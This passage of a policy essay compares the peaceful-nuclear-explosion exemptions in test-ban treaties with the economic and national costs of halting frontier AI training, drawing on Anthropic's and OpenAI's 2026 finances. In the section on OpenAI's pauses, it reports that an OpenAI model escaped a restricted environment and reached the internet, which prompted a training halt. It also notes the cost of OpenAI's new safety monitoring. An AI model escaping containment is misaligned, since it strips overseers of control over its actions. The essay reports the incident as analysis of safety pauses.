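The state carrying out an explosion also had to notify the other side. The first data were due 90 days before workers began placing the devices, or 180 days for a project above 100 kilotons. A shorter emergency procedure, which would have suited a burning gas well, let a state use up to 100 kilotons if it reported the decision immediately and supplied the data at least 30 days before placing the device.

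Inspectors who get close enough to measure a bomb may learn how it works, so the protocol restricted what they could see. They could not look inside the canister that held the device, read design documents or examine the firing equipment. The host's staff took any photographs the inspectors wanted, using an instant camera the inspectors had supplied, and each side received a copy. Inspectors who brought their own measuring equipment had to deliver two identical sets. The host chose which set they used and could keep the other for up to 30 days after the explosion, long enough to check it for hidden functions.

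In its briefing paper, the State Department called the result a breakthrough because the Soviet Union had never before agreed to on-site observation on its own territory. Inspections had been a point of deadlock in 1963, but in 1976 the Soviet Union accepted them on a narrower matter, as a condition of continuing a civilian activity it wanted.

But nobody ever used these procedures on a peaceful explosion. The treaty did not enter into force until December 1990, after the Soviet program had ended. By then, a new protocol had replaced the original. It required 180 days' notice of any explosion above 35 kilotons, after which the other side could announce an inspection. We therefore know what two rivals were willing to agree to, but not whether inspectors would have caught a violation.

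### Ruling out developmental testing

The yield limits left open what counted as peaceful. Engineers who wanted a cleaner or narrower explosive for civilian work would have to test it, and the test could also improve weapons. An agreed statement attached to the 1976 treaty therefore excluded developmental testing from the meaning of "peaceful application". It also excluded projects with test facilities, instruments or procedures related only to testing nuclear weapons or their effects, according to NTI's *PNE Treaty*. A state could still test a civilian device it was developing, but only at a weapon test site, where the explosion would count as a weapon test.

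This definition would have reclassified more than half of the Plowshare tests, which had served mainly to develop explosives.

Observers were not allowed to examine the device, but the restriction on instruments partly made up for this, because they could notice equipment that a canal project did not need. Below 100 kilotons there were no observers, so the other side had to rely on distant monitoring and the data it received. The United States and the Soviet Union could tolerate this gap because both could lawfully test weapons of up to 150 kilotons at their own sites. Disguising an 80-kiloton weapon test as a gas project would have gained them almost nothing. That would no longer be true if governments banned all weapon tests.

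### The Soviet offer of a moratorium

Jimmy Carter, who became US president in January 1977, proposed a five-year halt to all nuclear explosions, "whether they be weapons tests or so-called 'peaceful' nuclear explosions" (Leonard 2017). The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a comprehensive ban the same year.

*Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Warnke)* reports that on November 2, 1977, the Soviet delegation offered to add a moratorium on peaceful explosions as a protocol to the treaty. Warnke counted this among the steps in a breakthrough in the talks. The Soviet Union had the only sizable active program, so it was offering to give up something it used. One idea from the talks was that the moratorium should last until someone found a way to carry out peaceful explosions without any military benefit. The Soviet government could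 accept this without admitting that its program was worthless, and the other parties could expect the moratorium to last a long time.

The talks ended in 1980 without a treaty. Since the Soviet offer depended on one, the program continued for most of another decade.

### China's demand for an exemption

When negotiations on a comprehensive ban resumed in Geneva in 1994, neither superpower still had a program for peaceful nuclear explosions. China had never carried one out, but it wanted the treaty to permit them. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals could not "abandon forever any promising and potentially useful technology". China proposed that only the nuclear powers carry them out, under strict international monitoring. Russian nuclear officials gave Chinese scientists data to support the case that peaceful explosions could be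 safe and economical.

China had little evidence of a commercial benefit. In 1995 a committee of the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty concluded that the benefits envisaged in Article V had neither materialized nor been demonstrated, and that no state had an active program. China objected to this passage but let the committee adopt its report by consensus. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, Rebecca Johnson's history of the talks, recounts that most delegations at first considered the demand a bargaining chip but became less sure as China kept putting effort and prestige into it. Johnson clearly opposes peaceful explosions, so her reading of Chinese motives deserves some caution, but the record of successive proposals shows how long China held out.

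India added to China's difficulties by proposing an amendment that would also allow peaceful nuclear explosions by states that had already conducted one. India would have qualified because of its 1974 test. Pakistan opposed any exemption, arguing that such explosions contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons.

In February 1996 Iran suggested a compromise. A state could request a peaceful explosion in exceptional circumstances if it demonstrated a real benefit, and four-fifths of the parties would have to approve. Several delegations liked the idea because they expected no request to succeed. Opponents answered that even an exemption nobody could use might do harm, because a state would need research to prepare its case, and weapons laboratories could cite that research as a reason to keep their design teams together. Campaigners warned delegates that the proposal might become "a life-saver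 for the nuclear weapon laboratories". Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and Mexico opposed it, and by the end of March most delegations agreed with them.

China then retreated in stages. In March it accepted a ban on weapon tests of any size but still refused to give up peaceful explosions. On June 6 Sha said China could accept a temporary ban on them. Canada replied a week later that it saw no support for the concept and suggested that China record its view in a separate statement, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Thirty-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1996). China still wanted a reference in the treaty itself, so Canada helped it draft one that the other delegations could accept.

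The outcome was a paragraph in Article VIII, which covers reviews of the treaty. It lets any party ask a review conference to consider permitting underground peaceful explosions. If the conference agrees by consensus to permit them, it must recommend an amendment that would "preclude any military benefits". The parties would then have to adopt the amendment at a separate conference, again by consensus. Until they do, Article I forbids peaceful explosions along with all others.

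The treaty has not entered into force, and its first review conference is due ten years after it does. An amendment allowing peaceful explosions would have to preclude military benefits, and the American government's analysis of the treaty, reproduced in FAS's *Article VIII*, states that the United States does not foresee any way of doing that. China obtained a procedure for reopening the question, but any other party has two chances to block it.

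### Three questions for an exemption

The disputes over these clauses come down to three questions, which one can ask of any exemption from a limit on a dangerous technology:

1. Can an outsider tell the permitted act from the forbidden one?
2. Does the permitted act yield the benefit that the limit is meant to deny?
3. What do the parties lose if they close the exemption?

For peaceful nuclear explosions, the answers changed a great deal over 33 years:

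| | 1963 | 1976 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the acts apart | Possible, because debris mattered and purpose did not | Possible in part, by site, yield and on-site measurement | Easy under a complete ban, hard if civilian explosions were exempt |
| Forbidden benefit | Little, because underground weapon tests remained legal | Little for the two parties, which could test weapons up to the same yield | Substantial, from any explosion |
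| Loss from closing the exemption | Unknown and possibly large | An active Soviet program and a planned canal | Very little, since no program remained |

Peaceful and military devices did not become easier to tell apart in this period, but the negotiators of 1963 and 1976 made progress by basing their rules on what outsiders could observe, such as debris, location and yield, rather than on the builder's intentions. This made the rules easier to enforce, but they sometimes matched the danger poorly. The debris clause, for example, restricted canal excavation more than weapons testing.

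Whether a civilian explosion gave a country an otherwise forbidden military benefit depended on which weapon tests were legal. In 1976, an 80-kiloton explosion for a gas field would have given a nuclear power little data that it couldn't get from a lawful weapon test. Under a complete ban like the 1996 treaty, the same explosion would have been the only lawful source of such data. A stricter limit therefore makes an exemption more attractive to anyone who wants to evade the limit, and exemptions for commercial AI training would have the same problem.

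Governments had less to lose from closing the exemption for peaceful explosions as trials disappointed and programs ended. If the civilian value had remained high, negotiators in 1996 would have had to choose between a valuable industry and a complete ban. The history of nuclear test limits has no example of governments settling that choice. But a government may fight for an exemption even when it has hardly any present value. China had no industry to protect, yet by June 1996 other delegations feared that it would reject the treaty over peaceful explosions. They resolved this by giving China a way to raise the matter again, which barely weakened the ban.

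## Estimating what a training limit costs a leading firm

In the 1996 test ban negotiations, China held out for the right to conduct civilian nuclear explosions, though it had never used them. A leading AI firm facing a halt on training would have far more to lose, because it already earns billions of dollars a month from trained models. Its loss would depend on how soon customers wanted better models than its existing ones and whether rivals were still developing them.

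The estimates here are for a twelve-month halt on training frontier models, during which firms can keep selling existing models. The same method works for a milder limit with different inputs.

### Five quantities to keep apart

1. Revenue from existing models. This continues during a halt, so it is the starting point of the estimate and not itself a loss.
2. Growth that depends on the next model. Sales of an old model can still rise as more customers adopt it. Only the extra growth that a new model would have brought counts as a loss.
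3. The lead over rivals. If competitors keep training, customers can move to better models, and revenue from the old ones may shrink.
4. Computing contracts already signed. A halt saves money only if the firm can cancel the computing power it would have used for training, resell it or use it to serve customers.
5. Share value. This is a useful check, but it already includes expected profits, so adding a fall in share value to lost profits would count the same money twice.

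The cost of restraint is the gross profit the firm loses (revenue minus the cost of serving customers), less whatever it saves on training.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives the most detailed public accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. An amendment a week later added third-quarter results. The table takes half-year results from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, and quarterly results from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The first-quarter figures are the half-year results minus those for the second quarter.

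| Anthropic in 2026 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating result | $1.7 billion loss | $1.0 billion profit | $0.6 billion loss |
| Margin before stock pay and donations | −13 percent | 19 percent | 15 percent |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Most of it, $72.4 billion, is an accounting charge for the rising value of notes it had sold to investors, and has little to do with training and selling models.

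OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published no comparable accounts, but some figures have reached the press through its investors. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, with operating losses of $9.3 billion and $12.3 billion. In the second quarter, OpenAI therefore spent almost three dollars for every dollar it took in.

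"Highly profitable" fairly describes selling a finished model, but not yet the whole business, which includes training costs. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $33.2 billion and made an operating loss of about $1.3 billion. Without a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, it would have made a small profit. Its spending on computing fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s S-1*.

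The share of computing that goes to research is harder to determine. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports $2.4 billion for serving customers in the first half of the year and $9.7 billion for research and development. The $9.7 billion is probably the total for both, because adding the two figures conflicts with another account. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts all computing in the second quarter at $5.6 billion and describes the ratio of revenue to computing costs as already strongly positive in the first. If the half-year total had been $12.1 billion, first-quarter computing would have cost $6.5 billion, well above that quarter's revenue. If the total was $9.7 billion, research took about $7.3 billion, or 45 percent of revenue.

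Estimates of the gross margin vary just as widely. Serving costs of $2.4 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion would mean a margin of 85 percent. Before the filing, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimated a margin of about 44 percent for the second quarter. That estimate looks low, because it implies serving costs higher than Anthropic's entire computing bill for the quarter. But the 85 percent figure may leave out other costs of sales, such as fees to the cloud companies that resell the models.

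A fast-growing AI firm pays now for models that will bring in revenue later. A training halt would improve its accounts at first, because spending could fall within weeks while the lost sales would build up over months.

### Contracts that outlast a halt

How much the firm could cut its spending depends on its contracts. By early November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Rijo writes that the payments extend over roughly two decades. Spread evenly over twenty years, they would come to about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Tully examined seven of the contracts, worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70 percent of that amount.

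Anthropic's customers have made far smaller commitments. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that, as of June, contracts with customers guaranteed only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. Anthropic tells investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its own commitments. Even a halt that only slowed growth would therefore make those commitments harder to meet.

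But a firm that cannot cancel its chip contracts may still be able to use the chips to serve customers. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. During a halt it could replace those rentals with chips that it would otherwise have used for training. At the third-quarter rate the rentals cost $20 billion a year, more than the roughly $14.6 billion a year that research computing cost in the first half. A firm short of chips could thus recover much of its training budget without breaking a contract, but a firm with falling sales could not, because it would already have more chips than its customers needed.

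### A worked example

The following example is illustrative. A firm earns R = $5 billion a month at a gross margin of m = 50 percent. Its revenue would grow by g = 6 percent a month with new models and by h percent a month during a halt. S is the training spending it saves. Over twelve months,

revenue forgone = R × Σ [(1 + g)^t − (1 + h)^t], summed over t = 1 to 12

net cost = m × revenue forgone − S

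Suppose that in a shared halt, which rivals also observe, revenue growth slows to 3 percent a month but doesn't stop, because customers keep adopting the existing models. Suppose also that in a unilateral halt, revenue shrinks by 5 percent a month because some customers leave for the better models that rivals release. The table uses two values for S: the $14.6 billion a year that Anthropic's research computing seems to have cost in early 2026, and 30 percent of that, in case the firm can neither cancel nor reuse the other 70 percent.

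| Billions of dollars over twelve months | No halt | Shared halt | Unilateral halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 89.4 | 73.1 | 43.7 |
| Revenue forgone | 0 | 16.3 | 45.7 |
| Gross profit forgone | 0 | 8.2 | 22.9 |
| Net result if the firm saves 14.6 | 0 | gain of 6.4 | loss of 8.3 |
| Net result if the firm saves 4.4 | 0 | loss of 3.8 | loss of 18.5 |
| Revenue in the twelfth month | 10.1 | 7.1 | 2.7 |

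A firm that joins a shared halt breaks even within the year if it can avoid at least $8.2 billion in training costs, about 9 percent of the revenue it would have earned without a halt. If it halts alone, it must avoid $22.9 billion, or 26 percent. Having rivals stop too is therefore worth $14.7 billion to the firm, even if it saves no more on training than it would by halting alone. But each firm would do better by training while the others stopped, so a shared halt needs a way to verify compliance.

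The last row shows a loss that is not included in the annual totals. After a shared halt, the firm's monthly revenue is 29 percent lower than it would have been, and after a unilateral halt it is 73 percent lower. If growth only returned to 6 percent, the firm would never close either gap. It might recover part of the loss if researchers used the year to prepare better training methods, so that the next model improved by more than usual. A firm that had stopped alone would also have to win back customers who had switched suppliers.

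### How far to trust the inputs

The starting revenue is close to Anthropic's, which averaged $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. The 6 percent growth rate is close to OpenAI's, which was about 5.5 percent a month between the first and second quarters. Anthropic's revenue has been growing much faster, by about 35 percent a month in the second quarter and 14 percent in the third. The faster a firm would have grown with new models, the more it loses by going without them. If a firm would grow 10 percent a month with new models and 3 percent without, a shared halt would cost it $44.5 billion in revenue, almost as much as the unilateral halt in the table.

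Nobody has observed how fast revenue grows without new models, because the leading firms have never gone long without releasing one. If existing models could keep revenue growing at 5 percent a month, a shared halt would cost only $5.8 billion. Anthropic's older customers have been spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, but they also received several better models during that year, so the figure does not show how much of the growth came from adoption alone.

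Anthropic's slower third quarter provides some evidence of what happens when a firm falls behind. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to a period when the practical quality of Anthropic's models was weak compared with rivals'. Anthropic also lost about $600 million of revenue to discounts and lower prices on new models, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Total revenue still rose by 47 percent, so a decline of 5 percent a month may be too pessimistic for the first months of a unilateral halt. If revenue instead stayed flat for the year, the firm would lose $14.7 billion of gross profit, about as much as its research computing would cost. By the end of a year, however, it would be much further behind than Anthropic was that summer.

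Both estimates depend on the gross margin. At 85 percent, the firm would forgo $13.9 billion of gross profit in a shared halt and $38.9 billion in a unilateral one. The formula also assumes that serving costs fall along with revenue. A firm committed to paying for its chips would save little, so a unilateral halt could reduce its profit by almost the full $45.7 billion of lost revenue.

A training limit could reduce a firm's share value by far more than a year's profit. Before the listing, press reports put Anthropic's likely value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, or 22 to 29 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors were paying mainly for future sales, many of which depend on models Anthropic has yet to train. A 10 percent fall would erase $150 billion to $200 billion. The company could survive a lean year, as it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available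 credit at the end of September. But if investors concluded that it had permanently lost its place at the frontier, they would lower their estimates of its earnings for every later year as well.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI suspended training at least twice in 2026. On August 7 it said that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy, and that it would stop any Astra work that lacked stronger security, according to *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. On August 18 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the newest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from success. Some of this training had resumed by then, but the largest planned run remained on hold.

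The reports from September describe a separate halt, with a different cause and a wider scope than the suspension of a large run in August. According to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its top models on September 20, along with inference in which those models used tools, after one of them escaped a restricted environment and reached the internet. The text is a machine-written summary of a Verge article, so its details are uncertain. The large run suspended in August may have stayed on hold throughout the September halt.

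OpenAI alone paused training in August. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to pause, and Meta pressed ahead, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a new model would still arrive soon but that the pause would affect later releases. OpenAI's new monitoring system also used extra computing equal to about 20 percent of the inference it monitored, an overhead that continues after training resumes.

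The August pause seems to have cost OpenAI few immediate sales. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September 11, so many people were using Astra that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Its sales were then limited by its supply of chips, so any chips it had moved from training to serving customers would have brought in revenue. The pause was more likely to hurt OpenAI's competitive position months later, through the models it delayed.

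### Anthropic's delay and its share price

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment with users' intentions and human values. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American firms are "rarely more than a few months apart".

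In the worked example, growing at 3 percent instead of 6 percent for six weeks would leave revenue about 4 percent lower until the firm made up the lost time. That is a real cost, but much smaller than that of a year's halt.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors welcome restraint. The stock had been trading for less than two weeks and had fallen by more than 10 percent on its second day (Dina 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). The announcement also proposed legislation that would bind Anthropic's rivals, and it followed a weekend of rumors that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors may have been reacting to either. At most, the rise suggests that they did not expect a short delay to do lasting harm.

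Anthropic's managers also have unusual freedom to accept such a cost. As a public benefit corporation, the company must weigh its shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. An entity owned by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors. Outside investors who disliked a pause could sell their shares but could hardly force the company to resume training.

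Restraint may also help a firm keep its staff. Anthropic warns investors that employees could lose morale or leave if they felt the company was not living up to its values, and several prominent safety researchers have broken with it in recent months. OpenAI faced resignations before its own pauses. The formula leaves out the value of keeping such people, which could be large in a field with few experts.

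### Restraint alone and restraint together

Anthropic's earlier statements are consistent with a unilateral pause costing a firm more than a shared one. In February 2026 the company removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to the newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. In June the company supported a pause, provided that several leading laboratories in several countries "agree to stop under the same conditions", according to Fortune (2026).

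Mowshowitz finds the same position in the prospectus. In his reading, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. He also concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. This is one critic's interpretation, but Anthropic states in the amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of research that AI has dramatically accelerated.

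If AI speeds up AI research, a unilateral halt will cost a firm more. The firm would lose both its next model and that model's help in building the one after it, while its rivals' progress compounds. The example assumes constant growth rates, so it cannot capture this effect. A shared halt would not change a firm's relative position in this way, because no firm would have the better model to work with.

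Anthropic took the six-week delay without waiting for anyone else, which went further than the prospectus would have led investors to expect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He still considers stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Anthropic appears willing to bear a delay of weeks alone, but wants rivals to share the burden of a much longer one.

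### The antitrust obstacle

A joint halt would cost a leading firm less than halting alone, but American law makes it harder to arrange. A firm may stop training on its own whenever it likes. But the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among AI firms not to build better models would limit what they offered their customers.

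A safety motive might not protect an agreement among firms to halt training from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition is harmful. Courts allow many joint safety standards, so firms could probably agree on tests or security measures with less legal risk than on a halt.

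Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting in September, according to Siddiqui. Such talks carry antitrust risk even if every participant is sincere. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* also stresses how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree on how to slow down. The main legal route to a shared limit is therefore legislation, which would remove most of the antitrust risk and could bind firms that refused to join. Firms may lobby for it together, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not forbid joint efforts to influence lawmakers.

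### Calls for limits as business strategy

Critics suspect that firms call for limits because limits would help them. Some Chinese internet users dismissed OpenAI's August pause as fashionable marketing, 刘 reports. Others wondered whether laboratories would start to cite safety whenever a training run went badly, since outsiders can hardly tell a safety pause from a failed run. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, responded to the slowdown by arguing that the real danger is concentrating AI in a few companies.

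The worked example partly supports the critics. Under its assumptions, OpenAI would forgo about $3.6 billion of gross profit in a shared twelve-month halt, less than a third of its operating loss in the second quarter alone. It was spending at a rate of $76 billion a year, so the halt would make up for the lost profit if it reduced that spending by about 5 percent. A shared limit would also let the firm with the best models keep its advantage for a year without spending money to defend it, while a challenger would lose its chance to catch up.

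A financial motive for supporting a limit would not make a firm's safety concerns false, and the same limit can serve both profit and safety. A firm's unilateral decisions are better evidence of its priorities than its support for shared limits, because a firm that holds back alone bears the cost without any restraint from its rivals. For example, OpenAI kept its largest reinforcement learning run on hold in August while Meta and Anthropic carried on, although OpenAI's investors were already complaining about slow growth.

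## Estimating what a training limit costs a leading state

When only one firm stops training, many of its lost sales go to competitors. If those competitors are in the same country, the national economy loses much less than the firm does, so a government cannot estimate the national loss from a limit by adding up company losses. It has to consider four losses: investment and growth while the limit lasts, productivity gains in later years, benefits such as new medicines that would arrive late, and its lead over rival states. Economists can estimate the first two in dollars, but the third is mostly measured in years of life and the fourth in months of advantage, so the four cannot be added into a single total. The estimates here are for the United States, with China as its nearest rival.

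### Investment and growth during a limit

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4 percent. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by AI construction and software. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4 percent in the first estimate.

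If a training limit ended this boom, growth would slow by less than such figures suggest. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces. When an American firm imports chips for $1 billion, statisticians add $1 billion to investment and subtract $1 billion for imports, so the purchase leaves GDP unchanged. *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (Econbrowser, 2026) describes the net contribution of AI investment as "more modest" because so much of the money went abroad. Trade as a whole subtracted 3.2 percentage points from growth in the revised figures, according to *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026), though AI hardware accounts for only part of that.

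Some of the remaining spending would also move elsewhere. Rainey notes that home building shrank at a rate of 3.3 percent as data centers squeezed it out, so some electricians and builders would find other work. Suppose that AI investment equals 2 percent of GDP, that a training limit cuts it by a third, and that half of what firms would have bought is imported. The direct loss is then

2% × 1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 0.33% of GDP

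or about $100 billion a year in an economy that produces more than $30 trillion. These shares are only illustrative. The cut could be smaller, because firms would still need chips to serve customers. The total loss could be larger if AI shares fell sharply, since 牛 reports that wealthy households enriched by earlier stock gains have been leading the growth in consumption. One strong quarter is also a poor baseline. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP*, cites a forecast of 2.9 percent for the next one.

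Spending on data centers is a cost of producing AI and a poor measure of what the AI is worth. A data center that later stood empty would add as much to GDP during construction as one that ran at full capacity. The value comes later, when people use AI to produce more or to get something they want, and it may be much smaller or much larger than the spending. GDP also measures that value imperfectly. A free chatbot answer adds nothing directly, and a company's subscription counts as an expense, so it raises the company's own contribution to GDP only if the company then produces more.

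### Productivity in later years

Labor productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better place to look for that value. In American businesses outside farming, it was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The gain in the year to the second quarter was 2.2 percent. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher number because it reports one quarter's growth as an annual rate, and quarterly figures swing widely.

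A gain of 2.1 percent is close to the American average since the 1940s. It is higher than the roughly 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, but even if AI caused the whole difference, it would so far have added about 0.6 percentage points a year.

Forecasts range much more widely. In 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that widespread use of generative AI could add just under 1.5 percentage points to annual American productivity growth for a decade. Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), put the gain at no more than 0.66 percent over the decade. He was measuring total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labor and capital do not explain, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. A limit that postponed all of these gains by one year would lower annual output by about $450 billion on the Goldman Sachs estimate and about $20 billion on Acemoglu's,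 until the economy caught up.

Both forecasts predate the models of 2026, which can do far more than the tools the economists had in mind. Neither isolates the loss from a training limit, which is the extra productivity that the next models would bring. Businesses would keep adopting existing models under a limit. Suppose those models save 20 percent of the time on tasks that make up a quarter of all working hours. Full use would raise output per hour by about 5 percent. If businesses have so far obtained 30 percent of that gain, the remaining 3.5 percentage points could arrive over the next five years, at 0.7 points a year, without new training runs.

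New technologies have often spread slowly. The first American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but factories saw their largest productivity gains from electric motors in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt production lines around them. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, apply a similar idea to AI, arguing that temporarily limiting its use to automate AI research need not slow innovation overall, because talent and computing power could move to spreading AI through other fields. That seems right for chips, which can switch to inference quickly, but it is less obvious for people, since someone who designs training methods may not be much help in reorganizing a hospital. Fist and Khan's argument also concerns a narrower restriction than a halt to all frontier training.

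### Medical advances that arrive late

Amodei, whose company would bear some of the largest losses, has also made some of the strongest claims about how much everyone else would lose from delay. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants to slow the improvement of AI models because he thinks an extra year or two before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

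The human cost of a delay can be written as

deaths that could have been prevented = D × s × L

where D is the number of deaths a year that the new treatments would prevent, L is the length of the training limit in years, and s is the share of that delay that carries over to patients. About three million Americans die each year. If treatments from future models would prevent a third of those deaths, and a one-year limit delayed them by a full year, about one million people would die who could have lived longer. With s at 0.3, the number is 300,000.

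There are reasons to expect s to be well below 1. Treatments need years of laboratory work and clinical trials, and existing models can already help with both. A limit could also exempt specialized biological models. Fist and Khan want resources to go to tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But if a future model could shorten the trials themselves or find treatments that today's models never would, s could be close to 1. The figure for D is only a guess, and nobody could have given a comparable one for a nuclear test ban, because in 1963 fallout made health a reason to accept the limit.

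### Jones's model of growth and extinction risk

The economist Charles Jones put growth and danger into one equation in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, using AI makes consumption grow by a fraction g every year, but in each of those years there is a probability δ that it causes human extinction. Society chooses how many years, T, to use AI before stopping for good. Consumption then stays at the level it has reached. The aim is to maximize

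expected well-being = e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

The first factor is the probability that humanity survives T years. In the second, c₀ is today's consumption per person and u converts consumption into well-being, with extinction counted as zero. Using AI for one more year makes people richer but puts everything they have at risk. The best time to stop is when these balance:

u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = g ÷ δ

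where u′(c) is the well-being from one more unit of consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets it at about 6 for Americans today, based on studies of how much money people accept for taking small risks of death. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and another dollar matters less to them.

With growth of 10 percent a year and an extinction risk of 1 percent a year, g ÷ δ is 10. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society should use AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer at a 33 percent risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much well-being as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the accumulated risk is 4 percent. The table shows these two results and those for some other values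 of g and δ.

| Growth from AI per year | Extinction risk per year | If each doubling adds the same | If each doubling adds half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 40 years, 33% total risk | 4.5 years, 4% total risk |
| 10% | 0.5% | 140 years, 50% total risk | 11 years, 5% total risk |
| 10% | 2% | stop now | stop now |
| 5% | 1% | stop now | stop now |

The answer changes abruptly when the annual risk reaches a sixth of the growth rate. Above that level, society should stop at once under either assumption about well-being. Below it, the best stopping time depends heavily on how much people gain from becoming very rich, which nobody has been able to observe. If AI also reduces ordinary mortality in Jones's model, society should accept a much higher risk of extinction, because people are then weighing one risk of death against another, and extra years of life lose value more slowly than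 extra consumption.

A government would need to adapt Jones's model before applying it to a training limit. Since existing AI models would keep contributing to growth, g should be roughly the extra growth from new ones. If new models account for only 5 of the 10 percentage points, the bottom row of the table applies and the case for stopping is much stronger. Jones also treats the danger as fixed, whereas supporters of a temporary limit want to use the time to reduce it. Losing one year of 10 percent growth is about as bad for people as a 1.7 percent risk of death (10 ÷ 6), so a one-year halt would be worthwhile if it lowered the total risk of extinction by more than that.

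In the model, humanity as a whole decides whether to halt. A single state that halts gives up its own growth but removes only the risk from its own laboratories. If those laboratories account for half of the 1 percent risk, the state would give up 10 percent growth to avoid a 0.5 percent risk, and under the equation it should continue. Even a government very worried about extinction could therefore reject a unilateral limit but accept a shared one.

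### How long the United States could halt before China caught up

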